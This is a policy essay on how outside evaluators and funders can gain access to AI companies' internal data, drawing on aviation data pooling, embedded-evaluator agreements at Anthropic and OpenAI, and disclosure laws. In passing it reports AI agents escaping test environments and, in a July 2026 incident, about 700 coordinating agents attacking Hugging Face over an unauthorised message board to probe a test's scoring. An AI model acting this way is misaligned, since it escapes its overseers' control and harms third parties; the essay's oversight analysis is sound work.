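Since 2007 the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) has combined these data with government records. MITRE, which runs a research centre for the FAA, stores the airlines' data without identifying details. NBAA, a trade association for business aviation, argues that pooling is especially valuable for operators with too few flights to see their own risks. If a dangerous malfunction occurs once in 100,000 flights, an airline with 20,000 flights a year would see it about once in five years, but a pool of 10 million flights a year would contain about 100 cases annually.

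Participation is the programme's clearest success. By September 2020 it had data from 41 airlines, which accounted for 99% of air carrier operations, according to the FAA. But the confidentiality agreements that attracted the airlines also prevented FAA inspectors from using the confidential data in their oversight, and the inspectors did not receive even national trends. The programme still lacked a sound way to prioritise requests for analysis.

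Collecting data also does not ensure that anyone acts on them. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Flying magazine reports more than 15,000 near misses between helicopters and commercial aircraft there from October 2021 to December 2024, including 85 at extremely close range.

The NTSB, the US agency that investigates crashes, concludes in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* that the FAA had the data but did not analyse them well enough or act in time. According to an investigator's account in the Washington Examiner, the FAA mostly reviewed the encounters one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule. Staff also feared retaliation for reporting. Several reporting systems had captured the encounters, so the failure was not specific to ASIAS.

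AI companies could benefit from a similar pool. When models from four companies broke out of test environments run by the same firm, Irregular, the companies disclosed the incidents weeks apart. A shared, protected channel might have warned all four after the first case. But ASIAS would be a poor template for informing the public, because the promises that persuade companies to join also exclude outside researchers.

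### Government testers and the Hugging Face investigation

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models under voluntary agreements. The American institute signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and gained access to major new models before and after release. Governments can also use classified weapons knowledge that a nonprofit would not have.

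These agreements give officials early access, but researchers see only what the institutes or companies choose to publish. Coefficient Giving cites the two institutes' joint testing as an example of outside work with too little time and access, which leads to rushed and uncertain results. TNW reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, has said both institutes also struggle to keep staff.

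Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research had deeper access when they spent six days at OpenAI's offices after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. METR's August report described about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's scoring software worked, rather than steal the answers. Reaching that kind of conclusion requires internal records, because the damage at Hugging Face would not show why the agents caused it.

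To read every message and file in six days, each of the three investigators would have had to get through about 3,900 a day, or one every seven or eight seconds. They could therefore examine only part of the record closely, and may have missed a rare but important exchange.

OpenAI also had an unusually strong reason to cooperate. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so an outside account could help OpenAI's credibility. A company doesn't have this reason if nobody else knows about its incident.

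### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Later that month six companies signed a White House accord that, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), includes a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun giving outside evaluators access, on different terms.

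Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and that the two already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet.

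METR followed in October, when six of its researchers received Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch. Anthropic has set up three levels of access.

| Level | Example | What evaluators see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | SecureBio | Material for a narrow review | Anthropic, which must give permission |
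| Middle | None named | More internal information | The evaluator |
| Highest | METR | Nearly what an employee sees | METR, except for redactions in agreed categories |

Anthropic may remove information in agreed categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of a model's architecture. METR may describe what Anthropic removed and comment on whether the removal was justified. In its assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, METR was able to publish an awkward conclusion but not most of its best evidence.

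OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has a team of six for four months. It will examine whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, whether hard tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened inside the company, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms:

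- Apollo will publish two reports and state which questions it could not assess.
- OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
- Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
- If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. He is right about the wording. OpenAI offers "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use, chosen to suit each assessment, which is less than an employee's access. The rule on conversations is a further weakness, because staff often know about problems that no document records.

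Outside evaluators also need staff to feel free to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but interviews could be less useful if staff are afraid to speak, whatever the reason for the dismissals. Future agreements could list the subjects staff may discuss with evaluators without asking permission.

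The teams are also small. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure, and that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. That is true of a full audit, but METR's assessment suggests that six people can still answer a well-chosen question, so it matters a great deal who chooses the question.

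### Better reports and protection for testers

Outsiders could learn more from the test reports that companies already publish if those reports followed a standard. In 2025, Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk. Developers following it would explain which threat a test concerns, how they scored the test, which version of the model they tested, how hard they tried to draw out its abilities, how people performed on the same test, and how they reached their conclusion. With these details, forecasters could compare scores across models.

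Anyone can compare a company's published report with the STREAM standard and announce what is missing, without the company's help. STREAM does not give outsiders access to hidden data, however, and a company can ignore it. A small yearly grant could pay for these comparisons whenever a major model comes out.

Companies' terms of use often forbid attempts to defeat safeguards, so researchers who test released models without an invitation may lose their accounts or face a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 proposal that Coefficient Giving lists among useful earlier work, asks companies to promise not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts. Software companies have long made similar promises to people who report security flaws.

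Strauss and colleagues think companies probably need protection too, and propose limiting a company's liability when it gives researchers access to logs of real-world use. The protection would have to be narrow, because if it covered every harm the logs revealed, victims could lose their legal claims.

### What reaches regulators and what reaches researchers

Laws can require disclosure without any agreement from the company. Most of the new AI laws send the more sensitive information only to officials.

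| Law | What officials receive | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Safety plans, a report on each of the most capable models, and serious incidents | Summaries of the plans and reports, where necessary |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and regular summaries of risks from internal use | Safety plans, a report with each new model, and yearly anonymous summaries of incidents from 2027 |
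| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Safety plans |

California's AI law exempts the incident reports from the state's public records law, so researchers cannot obtain them by request. Companies may redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they must explain the nature of each redaction. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, though they do not have to undergo an outside audit.

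The European Code goes further, calling for companies to use qualified outside evaluators for the most capable models, with some exceptions. It also calls for them to give some evaluators free access after release and not to retaliate against good-faith testing. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, although the duties in the Act itself still apply to Meta. An Illinois bill introduced in 2025, HB 3506, proposed a yearly audit by an outside firm.

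Regulators can act on confidential data, for example by ordering a company to fix a problem. Such data is much less useful to forecasters and funders. Anonymous yearly totals would show a rise in incidents, but not whether the models, the safeguards or the amount of use had changed.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can ask national regulators to make very large online platforms and search engines hand over internal data for studies of large-scale risks. The AI Act gives researchers no equivalent route to data from companies that develop AI models. Until it does, a funder could encourage regulators to publish more detailed totals, and could pay researchers to specify which breakdowns would be useful.

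### What a funder can do without legal powers

A foundation cannot force a company to open its records, but Medtronic, Harvard and the airlines all agreed to open theirs when they could have refused. Medtronic did so during a scandal, Harvard when critics were attacking a study that regulators had relied on, and the airlines in return for protection and shared lessons. A funder should therefore have a standard contract and a trained team ready for when a company wants help, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face.

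**Publication rights.** A grant can require that the grantee be free to publish its findings, whatever they are. The company could have, say, 30 days to point out personal, dangerous or truly secret details, and the grantee could describe anything it removed.

Letting companies veto publication can greatly change what readers see. Suppose evaluators complete ten assessments, six favourable and four unfavourable, and companies block three of the unfavourable ones. Readers would see seven reports, of which 86% were favourable instead of 60%. With a public list of assessments, drawn up before the work starts, readers could at least tell that three were missing.

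Some companies will reject these terms, and the funder has to decide whether restricted access is better than none. A confidential review can still help a company fix a dangerous flaw, as SecureBio's narrow reviews for Anthropic may do. But the company benefits directly from that advice and can pay for it. A funder who wants public evidence should not pay for work the company can suppress.

**Joint bargaining.** An AI company can easily replace a single evaluator that insists on good terms. But only a small number of organisations can examine a leading AI company, and a few funders support several of them. If those funders put the same minimum terms in every grant, a company could not avoid the terms by choosing a different grantee. The terms might cover publication, time on site, freedom to interview staff and the evaluators' right to say what they could not check.

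A company could still hire a commercial firm, but it would then have to defend choosing an evaluator it pays, as Anthropic has to with Accenture. The loss of credibility may not deter it in an uneventful year, but would matter more after a serious incident. The funders would need advice on competition law, and should allow exceptions for emergencies, when a quick investigation on imperfect terms may be better than none.

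**Secure facilities.** If a company objects that outsiders might leak its model, a funder can pay to reduce that risk. The simplest way is a guarded room with computers that cannot connect to the internet. A more ambitious one is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer where an evaluator's private test can run on a company's private model without either side seeing the other's material. According to Coefficient Giving, the nonprofit OpenMined has built a trial version, but such methods need significant breakthroughs before they can replace direct access to the best models.

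Some researchers could not cope with YODA's platform, which suggests that the budget should cover staff as well as equipment. A funder could employ two or three analysts who know the secure system to help each visiting team. If a company still declines to give access when someone else pays for the security, outsiders have more reason to doubt that security was its main concern.

A foundation could set up a legal defence fund for good-faith testers without any company's consent. Suppose the fund covers 40 researchers a year, each with a 1% chance of a lawsuit that costs $400,000 to defend. The expected cost is $160,000 a year, with about a one-in-three chance of at least one lawsuit. A foundation could take on that risk, which few small research groups could bear alone. Early legal advice would also help researchers avoid tests that break the law. The fund could not stop a company from closing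 a tester's account, so testers would still need a safe harbour.

A grant can specify an independent source of data for researchers to use if they can't get access to a company's. For example, a funder could offer $600,000 for a study of chatbot logs and give the team four months to reach an agreement with a company. If the team fails, the money would instead fund a panel of users who donate their conversations. Without a deadline, a company that doesn't want to refuse openly could keep negotiating until the team runs out of money.

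Substitutes work best for released products. Researchers can test the models themselves, survey victims of fraud or pay users for their records, and a company can stop most of this only by blocking accounts. Substitutes work badly for rare harms, which only a company's full logs are likely to reveal. For models that a company uses internally but has not released, outsiders have almost nothing to measure. A funder who cares most about those models should put its money into the terms and staffing of embedded evaluators, and into research on what a disclosure law would need to require.
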